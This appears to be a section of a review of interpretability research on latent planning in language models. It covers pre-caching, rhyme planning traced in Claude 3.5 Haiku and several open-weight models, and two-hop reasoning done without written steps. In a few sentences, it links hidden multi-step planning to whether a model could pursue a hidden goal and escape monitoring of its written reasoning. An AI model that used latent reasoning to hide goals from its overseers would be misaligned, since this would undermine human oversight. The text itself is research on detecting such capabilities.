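The first test used a task designed to require pre-caching. At each step, a two-layer network received a random number x and a switch. It had to output x if the switch was off, and the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers if it was on. Computing ten sines at once is hard for such a small network, but it can compute one at each position and add them up when needed.

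The ordinary network did this. After the first layer, probes found sin(10x) at the position of each x, where it wasn't needed for the current output. The network learned to compute these sines even when the switch was on only once in a hundred steps, so about 90% of them were never used. In that setting, its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic network and 1.26 for one that always outputs zero.

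On natural text, the gap was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and measured their loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability given to the correct token. The ordinary model had a loss of 3.28 and the myopic one 3.40. A model that could not use earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. They also trained a model to focus entirely on the next token while a frozen ordinary model supplied the earlier activations. Its loss was 3.26, which suggests that preparing for later tokens reduces an ordinary model's accuracy on the next token very little.

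Wu and colleagues concluded that breadcrumbs explain most of the look-ahead in small models. They then continued training Pythia models of 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using both ordinary and myopic training. From 70 million parameters upward, the gap between the two versions grew with size, so larger models seem to rely more on pre-caching. This evidence is less direct, because the Pythia models had already been trained the ordinary way and might have learned something different if their training had been myopic from the start. All the texts were also only 64 tokens long, which leaves little room for preparation to improve later predictions.

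### Features that the next word doesn't need

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, point out a third possibility, which they call circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature that helps predict the next token at one position will tend to appear at other positions, even where it has no use.

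Rofin and colleagues tested this on a network trained to predict legal moves in Othello. Many squares have no effect on which moves are legal next, yet probes could partly recover what was on them. The researchers retrained the network and traced how each part of the training signal contributed to the features representing these squares. Predicting the next move had no detectable effect, pre-caching contributed somewhat, and circuit sharing apparently contributed more.

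The test on natural text used tiny language models trained on simple children's stories. The ordinary models reached a loss of 2.53 and the myopic ones 3.29. This gap is six times the one in GPT-2, which fits poorly with the idea that pre-caching matters little in small models, but the models and texts differ too much to say why the gap is larger. Both kinds of model represented grammatical features about equally well, so pre-caching must have helped with something other than simple syntax.

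Rofin and colleagues then asked whether pre-caching explains why later tokens are decodable in a larger model, Gemma 2 2B. They removed one feature at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They then divided the total change at later positions by the change at the next token. This ratio is high for pre-cached features and low for direct ones, which mainly help predict the next token. They also trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five positions further ahead, and checked which features those maps relied on.

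The maps relied *less* on features with high ratios. Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. They conclude that look-ahead in language models comes from overlap between the features that different positions need, not from implicit planning.

The result supports breadcrumbs as an explanation of what linear probes find a few tokens ahead, but it doesn't rule out planning. Planning features have to shape the words before the goal, so many of them will also help predict the next token. For example, Qwen-3's "accountant" feature immediately raises the probability of "an", so the method behind this result could class it as direct, even though it meets both conditions for latent planning. And pre-caching doesn't have to involve planning, since the stored sines are inputs to a later calculation and don't represent any later output.

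### What decoding can support

Hanna and Ameisen object to studies that treat successful decoding as planning. They exempt Pal and colleagues, who didn't use the word "planning". To test their objection, they repeated Dong and colleagues' animal experiment. They gave models the first sentence of a story and asked for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. They then trained a probe on the last token of the prompt to predict which of the four most common animals would appear. With Llama-3 8B, which Dong and colleagues also used, the probe's F1 score was between 0.6 and 0.7 in almost every layer, close to the original result.

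They then took a second prompt that had led to a different animal and copied its activations at the last token, in every layer, into the first prompt. If the model had stored its choice there, it should have written the second animal. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases for every model they tested, and in most cases the animal didn't change.

This is good evidence that the probe had not found a stored decision that determines which animal the model names. The model may still have had a plan, because other positions in the prompt kept their original activations and might also have encoded the choice. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge this, and note that the intervention worked better on Llama-3 8B than on the other models. But they doubt that the task requires planning. One model wrote "a small, curious fox", and those adjectives would suit many other animals, so the model didn't need to choose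 the fox before it reached the noun.

Both groups they criticize had already conceded part of the point in their papers. Dong and colleagues say it remains to be investigated whether these representations influence the output. Pochinkov and colleagues define planning to mean that later content can be decoded, and they set aside the question of mechanism. They add that a sufficiently complex probe might infer plans that aren't there, and that a failed probe doesn't prove there is no plan.

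Under their definition, the even-number model plans, so the definition is too broad for most purposes, including judging whether a model could pursue a hidden goal. Decoding is still useful for finding where a plan might be, which researchers can then test by intervention, as they have done with rhymes.

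## Rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, went beyond decoding and traced the causes of a single rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They found that candidate rhymes were already active before the model wrote the first word of the line, and that changing these candidates changed the line. They had expected the model to improvise, writing most of the line without regard to the rhyme and choosing a rhyming word only at the end.

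### Building an attribution graph

Their main tool was the attribution graph, a diagram of how internal features influenced other features and the output for one input. Individual neurons make poor building blocks for such a diagram because most respond to several unrelated things. In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored transcoders as an alternative. A transcoder imitates the multilayer perceptron in a transformer layer. It has many more units than the original, but only a few are active at a time. These units are the features, and many respond to a concept that a person can recognize.

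Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a version called a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the imitated output of that layer and every later one:

aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗ xₗ)

ŷₗ = Σₖ≤ₗ Dₖ→ₗ aₖ

Here xₗ is the vector that reaches layer l, aₗ lists how active each of that layer's features is, and ŷₗ approximates the perceptron's output. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. Training adjusts the weights E and D to bring ŷₗ close to the real output, with a penalty for active features.

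The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active on each token. Its reconstruction error was 21.7%. In a smaller, 18-layer model, replacing the perceptrons with a transcoder changed the most likely next token in about half of the test cases, although the test excluded the easiest predictions.

To explain one output, the researchers go through five steps:

1. They run the prompt through the original model and record how much each position attends to the others. The replacement model reuses these attention patterns.
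2. They add "error nodes", which supply whatever the features fail to reproduce. The replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.
3. They work backward from the output. With the attention patterns fixed, a feature's direct effect on a later feature is its activation times a constant weight, and the later feature's total input is the sum of these effects.
4. They prune the graph, typically removing about 90% of its nodes while losing about 20% of the behavior it explains. Hundreds of nodes may remain, so they group features with similar roles by hand.
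5. They suppress or add features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The last step matters most because the exact match in step 2 holds by construction, so it doesn't show that the original model computes its output the same way.

### Two rhymes at the line break

The test prompt asks for a rhyming couplet and supplies the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". If Haiku takes the most likely token at each step, it continues with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

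The graph for "rabbit" leads back to the line break, which is a separate token. Features at the word "it" activate features for rhymes with "it", which activate features for "rabbit" and "habit". These then promote the word "rabbit" at least seven tokens later. The features for the planned words seem to be ordinary ones that also respond when the model reads those words.

Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by changing the features at the line break. In some tests, they kept the words "His hunger was like a starving" and measured what came next. In others, they had the model write the whole second line 500 times for each change. The table shows the most common endings.

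| Change at the line break | Ending after "His hunger was like a starving" | Ending when Haiku writes the whole line |
|---|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% | habit 34%, it 34%, rabbit 22% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% | it 44%, habit 26%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | crab, it 7%, rat 6% | it 30%, others at most 1% each |
| Suppress both and inject "green" | green 17%, gremlin green 14%, rat's green 10% | green 73%, sheen 3% |
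| Suppress the "it" rhyme | jaguar 35%, cobra 21% | blabber 5%, grabber 4% |
| Suppress the "it" rhyme and inject an "ee" rhyme | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10% | glee 14%, see 5% |

When the researchers fixed the start of the line and suppressed "rabbit", Haiku almost always chose "habit", even though "like a starving habit" makes little sense. The model evidently relied heavily on the words it had prepared. Suppressing the rhyme features also reduced the "rabbit" and "habit" features to less than 10% of their usual strength, which confirms that the rhyme sound produced these candidate words. Haiku then chose animals that don't rhyme, such as "jaguar". When the researchers injected a different sound, it chose "chimpanzee".

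Lindsey and colleagues also replaced "rabbit" and "habit" with "green" at each token in turn, but this affected the final word only at the line break. If Haiku had been improvising, the line break should have had no special role.

When Haiku wrote the whole line without intervention, "rabbit" ended it only 22% of the time, so the couplet above is just one of several likely outcomes. Suppressing "rabbit" nearly eliminated that ending but didn't make "habit", the other candidate, more common. More lines ended in "it" instead, as in "So with his beak, he quickly nabbed it". Even with both words suppressed, the model produced rhymes or near-rhymes such as "bit" and "gift". It may have had other plans that the graph missed, or it may have improvised.

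### Writing toward the planned word

These results are evidence of forward planning, because a representation at the line break causes the model to write a particular word several tokens later. To test for backward planning, Lindsey and colleagues made a separate graph for the word "like". In this graph, the "rabbit" features at the line break promoted features for comparisons, which in turn promoted "like". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and let the model continue from "His hunger was", it changed the middle of the line to suit a new ending, writing "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit".

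The "green" results also support backward planning. With the start of the line fixed, the three most common endings all contained "green" but added up to only 41%, and Haiku often had to add an extra word, as in "gremlin green". When it could write the whole line, it ended on "green" 73% of the time, as in "evaded the farmer, so youthful and green", even though the injection was only a third as strong. Being able to choose the earlier words apparently made it easier for Haiku to end on the planned word.

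The couplet therefore meets both conditions for latent planning, although the evidence for forward planning is stronger. The evidence for backward planning is one traced word in one poem and a set of rewritten lines whose fit the reader has to judge. The paper's other example of backward planning is a math problem in which Haiku works back from an answer the user suggested.

### Twenty-five poems

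To test whether the effect was specific to this couplet, Lindsey and colleagues injected the features for "rabbit" and "green" in a random sample of 25 poems. Haiku ended its line with the corresponding word in 70% of cases. If they tried each word once in each poem, that is 35 successes out of 50.

After the line "The silver moon casts its gentle light", Haiku originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" injected, it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Neither word rhymes with "light", so the injected plan overrode the rhyme scheme. The lack of a reported baseline matters little because Haiku would be very unlikely to write these lines without the injection.

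The scoring may have been loose, however. One of the listed successes for "rabbit" is "Soft and slow like a timid hare", which doesn't contain the injected word, though it suggests that the features represent the idea of a rabbit as well as the word. Some other successes are strained. For example, given a first line about a bot named Claude, the model wrote that it "tried to be helpful and green".

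The 70% figure measures how often Haiku follows a plan that the researchers put in place, not how often it makes its own. The only evidence of how often it makes its own is that the researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that they found none in the rest because the transcoder may lack features for those words or because the model may not always plan. The true share could therefore be higher than half.

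### Whether two candidates amount to search

Lindsey and colleagues describe Haiku as considering several possible endings, but they don't claim that it searches. Haiku does generate alternatives, since "rabbit" and "habit" are active at the same time and each can end the line. But these alternatives are single words, and nobody has shown that Haiku works out a line leading to each one, or compares the lines, before it starts writing.

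The candidates also show no sign of competing at the line break. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the "habit" features stayed at 98% of their usual strength. If "rabbit" had been inhibiting the "habit" features, they should have become stronger. In the Sokoban network, by contrast, competing routes suppress each other until one remains. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the technique used on Haiku blocks some indirect effects between features and could have hidden such competition.

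Haiku may not need to choose between the two rhymes at the line break. After "His hunger was like a starving", it still gave "habit" a probability of 19%, so both endings were still possible at the last word. When software samples each token from the model's probabilities, an early word such as "like" or "a" can make one ending more likely than the other, and part of the choice would then happen in the text instead of inside the network.

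The couplet shows only limited planning within a single forward pass. In the pass that reads the line break, the model uses the rhyme sound and the subject to find a couple of words that could end the next line, which takes only a few steps. Later passes can use the result, so no single pass has to compose the whole line.

### What the method leaves out

The graphs would be poor at revealing a search even if one took place, because by default they show only active features. If Haiku had evaluated other rhymes and ruled them out by suppressing their features, those features wouldn't appear. The failure to find an evaluation step is therefore only weak evidence that there isn't one.

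The graphs also don't show why the model attends to particular earlier words, because the method fixes the attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". Their graph shows that the model wrote "Sally" because that name came earlier, but not why it attended to the name. In the couplet, the graph likewise shows information moving from the line break to the end of the next line, but not why the model attends to the line break when it needs the rhyme.

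Error nodes hide more of the computation, because they affect other nodes but have no traceable causes. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes and present them as proof that certain mechanisms exist, not as a measure of how common those mechanisms are.

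A transcoder can also produce the right output through a different computation from the original model's. *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful …*, a research post, demonstrates this in a toy model whose workings are known. The transcoder replaced several dependent steps with a sum of one-step computations, and the penalty for active features encouraged this. The post also gives preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models. The number of steps in an attribution graph is therefore an unreliable measure of how much sequential work a model does in one pass, and it may be too low.

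The interventions avoid some of these problems because they take place in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues found that their graphs predicted the effects of a change reasonably well a few layers later, but much less well many layers later. Suppressing "rabbit" meant setting its features to minus ten times their usual activation, which does far more than switch them off. The results therefore show that these features can control the rhyme, but not how much they normally contribute to it.

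### The same couplet in Claude Opus 4.6

These experiments all used one model, but Maar and colleagues have since reported similar planning circuits in open-weight models. Anthropic also repeated the couplet experiment on the larger Claude Opus 4.6, with a method that doesn't use transcoders. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents the method, which trains one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description.

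At the line break, the description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited it, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activation at the line break. When this change was large enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, at about equal rates.

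The descriptions alone would be weak evidence, because this method often produces made-up details. The one for this couplet quotes a line about wearing a white jacket and painting in the summer, which isn't in the prompt. The steering is better evidence, though it worked only about half the time and some lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may be spread over several tokens or matter most at a different layer.

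Opus 4.6 may also have relied partly on memory. Without steering, it completed the couplet with exactly the same line as Haiku. Anthropic had published that line in March 2025, so Opus 4.6 may have seen it in training. Even if it had, the steering results would show that what the model represents at the line break affects how the next line ends. But they would be weaker evidence that it had worked out the rhyme itself, and an unpublished couplet would make a better test.

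## Tests of rhyme planning in open-weight models

Only Anthropic can examine the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so other researchers have looked for rhyme planning in models whose weights anyone can download. Three studies from 2026 reached conclusions that seem to conflict. Maar and colleagues called implicit planning "universal" and found it in models with as few as 1 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen found little backward planning in couplets, even in models with 14 billion parameters. *Where's the Plan?* reports that only one of 14 models relies on rhyme information at the line break, where Anthropic found Haiku's candidate rhymes.

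The results conflict less when we consider what each experiment could detect. A model can write a line that rhymes with "brick" in two ways. It can choose an ending at the line break and write toward it, or it can start the line before choosing an ending and use "brick" to find a rhyme when it gets there, because attention gives every later position access to that word.

### "An" before "accountant"

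The shortest plans, such as choosing "a" or "an" to suit the next word, are the easiest to test. Hanna and Ameisen gave six Qwen-3 models 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which called for "an", and recorded which article each model wrote next. All the models wrote "a", the more common article, in over 80% of the cases that required it. The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, never wrote "an". The models with 4 and 8 billion sometimes wrote it when required, and only those with at least 14 billion did so reliably.

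The smaller models could work out the answer but didn't use it to choose the word before it. In the counting version of the task ("There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there"), they gave the right number when the researchers supplied the right verb. When they had to choose the verb themselves, they wrote sentences like "there are 1 dog".

The size a model needed also depended on the task. Models with 8 billion parameters always chose "is" correctly in the counting task, but no model wrote the Spanish article "la" in more than 60% of the cases that required it. Hanna and Ameisen infer that models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with common patterns, and don't have one general planning mechanism.

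Maar and colleagues found signs of the same kind of planning in all 23 of their models. They steered the models at the end of a question, for example toward "heart" when the question described an eye. The models then wrote "a" more often and "an" less often. This is compatible with the failures of the small Qwen-3 models, because it shows only that steering can change how often a model writes each article, not that the model reliably chooses the right one without steering. The questions were also easy, and each followed two worked examples, one with "a" and one with "an".

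Another concern is that the steering vector may affect the article directly, without going through the noun, because it averages everything that differs between two sets of questions. A counting test on Gemma3 27B is evidence against this. For one question with the answer "are 3", steering toward "1" made the model write "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When Maar and colleagues instead added "is" to the prompt, the model never wrote "1", so the steering must have changed the number as well as the verb. But the effect was unusually strong for this question. Across the whole test, steering changed the number in at most 9% of cases.

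### Steering toward another rhyme

For the main experiment, Maar and colleagues used ten rhyme families, which are sets of words with the same ending sound. They had Claude write 105 first lines for each family, computed the steering vectors from 85 of them and tested them on the other 20, with 50 completions per line. The Gemma, Qwen and Llama models they tested had between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Most came in two versions, a base model trained only to predict text and one further trained to follow instructions.

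Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the original one. The exceptions were the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which rhymed poorly even without steering.

This is weak evidence of a plan. Steering at the last word typically worked best in early layers, where the activations probably still represent mostly the word itself. Pushing "brick" toward the "-ain" sound is then much like replacing it with "pain". Any model that can rhyme has to use the sound of that word, so the change would affect its output even if it didn't compute the rhyme until just before the rhyming word.

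In the more informative regeneration test, the model fills in the second line's last word without seeing the first line. In all 23 models, the filled-in word belonged to the intended rhyme family more often than expected by chance. When steering changed the intended rhyme, the resulting lines led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to the original one. The words before the rhyme therefore depend on which rhyme is intended.

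Part of this effect could come from the subject of the poem. A first line that ends in "night" may lead to a second line about darkness, and "light" would be a natural ending for that line. The steered couplets partly address this, because their first lines were written for a different rhyme. But the steering vector could encode some of the subject as well as the sound, since it comes from lines that end in a limited set of words.

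The test also doesn't show how early the preparation begins. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced much of it to two attention heads that read from the end of the first line. Given "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick / And stood for years, enduring", the model ordinarily finished with "every trick", but when steered toward "-ain" it preferred "sun and rain".

The researchers then ran the model without steering and replaced only the output of these two heads with their output from the steered run. This reproduced 89% of the shift from "every" to "sun", and between 59% and 93% across four couplets. The heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they usually affect the output only near the end of the second line. In this example, the model produced "sun" partly because a word like "rain" was coming, which is backward planning over only about three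 words.

### Looking back when the rhyme is due

Hanna and Ameisen found more direct evidence that models look back. They gave Qwen-3 models 985 first lines on 43 topics. The 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% if words that share only a vowel sound, such as "craze" and "page", also count. They then traced up to 100 successful rhymes per model.

Partway through the second line, the larger models usually retrieved the sound they needed to rhyme with, as in the "Fury burns" couplet described earlier. This retrieval was triggered by features that signal the end of a line is near, and the models showed little sign of planning before then.

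Several interventions support this account. When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened the "near the end" features early in the second line, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two tokens too soon. When they suppressed these features in lines that had all rhymed before, fewer than 20% still rhymed, though the text stayed fluent. Redirecting five attention heads away from the first line also reduced rhyming, but by less. A model can evidently rhyme well by attending to the first line when the rhyme is due.

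To look for a longer plan, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and strengthened those from a couplet with a different sound. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, and the words leading up to it changed too. To check whether those words suited the new rhyme, they removed the last word from both the original line and the steered line, then had the model finish each one with the steering still on. The new rhyme was equally likely in both cases, so the steered wording had not helped the model reach it.

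In a small minority of couplets, however, a feature for a specific word such as "night" became active shortly before that word, as the model wrote a phrase like "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen steered with such features in the middle of simple children's stories, the models sometimes produced fitting phrases, such as "recurring dream". But even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of the outputs contained the target word, made sense and adapted the preceding words to it.

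### A rhyme stored at the line break

Activation patching can test whether a model stores information about the rhyme at an intermediate position or attends back to the first line's last word when it generates the rhyme. *Where's the Plan?* used pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". Each prompt also included the first few words of the second line, such as "and hoped that". The researchers replaced the activations at one position with those from the other prompt and counted how often the second line then rhymed with the other word. A successful patch turned the "fright" couplet into one ending "someone would appear".

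The table shows how often the rhyme changed when they patched every layer at a single position, for four of the 14 models.

| Model | Patch at the first line's last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

A patch at the line break leaves the first line's last word intact, so a model can still attend to that word and recover the original rhyme. Thirteen of the 14 models behaved as if they did this, changing their rhyme in at most 7% of cases. Only Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme more often.

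The other models also have rhyme information at the line break. In the largest Qwen and Llama models, a probe at the line break predicted the eventual rhyming word better than a probe at the next position. In the Gemma-3 family, this advantage grew from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. Yet patching the line break in the 12-billion-parameter model had no effect, so the information can become easier for a probe to read without the model using it.

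Gemma-3-27B has 62 layers. Patching the last word works well in the early layers but largely stops working around layer 30, where patching the line break begins to work. The effect at the line break peaks at layer 33, where patching that layer alone redirects 63% of the rhymes. This estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 48% to 78%, because it comes from only five pairs of prompts. A cross-check by steering, with ten rhyme families and more data, also showed the switch around layer 30.

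Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 copy most of the rhyme information from the last word to the line break. The researchers changed only the last word's activations, recorded the resulting output of these heads at the line break, and inserted that output into an otherwise normal run. This changed the rhyme in 57% of cases, which is 90% of the effect of the best single-layer patch. The same test with random sets of heads had no effect.

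Maar and colleagues also found that Gemma3 27B and the smaller Gemma2 9B, which *Where's the Plan?* doesn't cover, both respond to steering at the line break. They found a feature in Gemma2 9B that responds to words rhyming with "night". It is also active at the line break after a line ending in one of these words, but not at the end of the couplet, where the model has no more rhymes to make. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B doesn't respond to line breaks.

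Gemma3 27B can still rhyme without the information stored at the line break. It continued to rhyme well when Maar and colleagues prevented later positions from attending to only the line break or only the last word, but rhyming collapsed when they blocked both. The words leading up to the rhyme fit it best when the model could attend to both positions.

The model may also store only the sound to match there, rather than a specific final word. The patching experiments count any word that rhymes with the other prompt, so the results don't distinguish between these possibilities. Maar and colleagues tried to steer toward a specific word, "night" or "light", at the line break. In their example, this changed the word's probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B, a smaller effect than they got by steering toward a whole rhyme family. In Haiku, by contrast, Lindsey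 and colleagues could usually make a line end with a specific word.

### Why the conclusions differ

The table summarizes the three studies. Hanna and Ameisen have two rows because their tasks gave different results.

| Study | Models | Intervention | Forward planning | Backward planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues, couplets | 23 models, 1B–32B | Steering toward another rhyme family, usually at the last word | In all models | In all models, judged by filling in the last word without the first line |
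| Hanna and Ameisen, "a" or "an" | Qwen-3, 0.6B–14B | Suppressing or strengthening features for the coming noun | Yes, two tokens ahead | Yes, but reliable only at 14B |
| Hanna and Ameisen, couplets | Qwen-3, 0.6B–14B | Steering rhyme features at the end of the first line | At 8B and 14B, about 40% of the time | Little |
| *Where's the Plan?* | 14 models, 0.6B–70B | Patching at the last word or the line break | Stored at the line break only in Gemma-3-27B | Not tested |

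Part of the disagreement comes from Maar and colleagues' looser definition of forward planning, which only requires a model to encode a property of the goal. The sound of "brick" is a property of every word that rhymes with it, so almost any model that can rhyme meets this definition. Steering at the last word doesn't show that a model represents the future output itself.

The two tests of backward planning in couplets also differ in sensitivity. The regeneration test removes both the first line and the steering, so the model can predict the rhyme only from the remaining words. Hanna and Ameisen left both in place, which gave the model other ways to find the rhyme and could have hidden a small benefit from the wording. But a model could pass the regeneration test by planning only a very short phrase. If it retrieved the rhyme near the end of the line and then wrote "in the night", it could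 pass because "in the" makes "night" more likely, even if it hadn't planned the rest of the line.

The results are therefore mostly compatible. Preparing for a rhyme a few words in advance seems common, at least in models that rhyme well. Few of the open-weight models tested store the rhyme at the line break, before the line begins. None of the three studies shows that an open-weight model usually picks a specific final word at the line break and writes the whole line toward it, as Haiku sometimes seems to do.

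### Tests on smaller models

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) had already cast doubt on the idea that all language models plan. The researchers gave Gemma-2-2B the opening of the carrot couplet that Anthropic had used, and the model continued "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They looked for features that pointed to a later word and whose suppression removed that word, changed the next word and changed at least one word in between. No features met these criteria, and those promoting "habit" mattered only just before the model wrote it. This is only one poem, but the result fits the pattern in other small models.

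The same model did sometimes plan when writing code. In one task, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second item. After the list's name, it wrote a comma, which it needed before the sorting rule ending in the index "1". When Nainani and colleagues suppressed a feature for "1" at an earlier token, the model closed the bracket instead. It improvised on other programming tasks, and even for other tokens in the same program.

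The most thorough later replication also has a mostly negative result. In April 2026, Jacopin's *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* claimed that Anthropic's finding about the line break replicated in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Jacopin's September follow-up, *Planning or Improvisation?*, corrected this claim. The earlier intervention had worked at the last token before the rhyme, where it could directly influence the next word, and not at the line break.

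The follow-up tested four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In one experiment, Jacopin injected a word such as "around" at the line break and let Gemma 2 2B write the whole line. The injected word came first in 703 of 720 lines, but the line endings didn't change to rhyme with it. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymed with the original poem.

These injections relied on features that Jacopin had selected for the words they promote, so they could have missed a plan in another form. A patching experiment on Gemma 2 2B avoided this problem by replacing all the activations at the line break with those from a poem that differed only in the preceding word. The rhyme changed to match the other poem in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch. The experiment would have detected a rate of 1.4%, so any effect must be very small.

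This is good evidence that Gemma 2 2B doesn't rely on a rhyme stored at the line break. It doesn't show that the model chooses its rhymes at the last moment, because the model could still read the previous line's last word at any point. Jacopin presents the result as a limit on where Anthropic's finding applies, not a refutation, and says the models' small size may explain it.

Jacopin also reran the steering experiment of Maar and colleagues on three models. Steering cut the rhyming rate of Llama 3.2 3B from 60% to 30%, but raised that of Gemma 2 2B by 20 percentage points. This may be partly because the steering vectors were about ten times longer in Gemma 2 2B, so the same multiplier produced a much larger change in its activations. However, the rerun used a layer four-fifths of the way through each network, whereas Maar and colleagues had chosen the best layer for each model. The rerun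 is therefore better evidence of how sensitive the method is to its settings than of whether the original results hold.

### Growth with scale

The best evidence that planning grows with scale comes from the "an" task, on which Hanna and Ameisen compared models from one family and found the relevant features inside them. Success rose steadily with size, and the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models already had weaker versions of the mechanism. When these models failed to write "an", far fewer features for the upcoming noun were active than when they succeeded. But this task involves planning only two tokens ahead, and in couplets the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models showed only slight signs of better backward planning.

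Maar and colleagues found that larger models generally scored higher on their measures, but those scores partly reflect skill at rhyming, and larger models rhyme more often. The point in the second line where steering first changed a model's predictions depended much less on size.

Size alone doesn't determine whether a model uses a rhyme stored at the line break. Gemma2 9B does, while the larger Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B don't. One possible reason is that Gemma models treat the line break as a separate token, whereas Qwen and Llama merge it with a preceding comma. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller Gemma-3 models also have a separate token and don't use a rhyme stored there.

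Training may also affect how much a model plans. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary next-token training does little to encourage planning, because the training text supplies the correct "an" even if the model would have written "a". Reinforcement learning may encourage it more, because the model has to continue from its own outputs, including its mistakes. In the study by Maar and colleagues, instruction-tuned models tended to score higher than their base versions. Nainani and colleagues found a similar difference in Gemma-2-2B. The base version also planned when writing code, but it did worse on tasks that involved planning than on those it could solve by improvising.

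## Combining facts without written steps

A model can prepare a rhyme with little more than a sound to match and a word that fits. Most longer plans would take several steps, each depending on the result of the one before. Researchers test whether models can take such steps in their activations by asking questions that chain two or more facts and require an immediate answer. In late 2024, the best models correctly answered fewer than one in ten of the most carefully screened questions. By January 2026, one model correctly answered 60% of a different set. Models can still fail to combine two facts they know, and recent experiments on small networks help explain why.

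### Two lookups in order

One such question is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Researchers call each factual lookup a hop and the intermediate fact, here 86, the bridge. The model has to find the bridge first because nothing else in the question identifies the element.

To add Tesla's age at death to the atomic number of gold, the model could do both lookups in the same layers, since neither needs the other's result. In the radon question, the second lookup needs the result of the first. If the model writes nothing, the number 86 is available only to the layers above the one that produced it.

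To answer this question, a model has to start its next step from a result it hasn't written down. Most hidden planning over several steps would need the same ability, because the model would have to work out what an action would lead to, and then what that would lead to. Answering the question isn't itself latent planning as defined above, since the model writes "radon" straight away and no later output shapes an earlier one.

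Like a low limit on path-finding, a low limit here would be good news for monitoring written reasoning, as *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) points out.

### Finding the bridge in time

Lindsey and colleagues traced a two-hop answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model they used for the rhyme experiments. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin".

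Interventions supported this account. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Haiku gave answers that weren't capitals.

They also replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so Haiku must have used the state represented in its activations to find the capital. This is strong evidence of two hops, but only for one prompt. Even for that prompt, the graph contained a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that didn't go through Texas.

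In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) examined when each hop happens. They gave six open-weight models, with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters, prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. To see whether a model had found the bridge, they copied its activation at "Imagine" into an unrelated prompt that made the model describe what the activation represented.

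The model named the bridge in 41% to 78% of cases, usually from activations in early layers. The answer became readable in later layers, at the last word of the prompt. When the 40-layer Llama 2 13B answered correctly, the bridge first appeared around layer 8 on average and the answer around layer 17.

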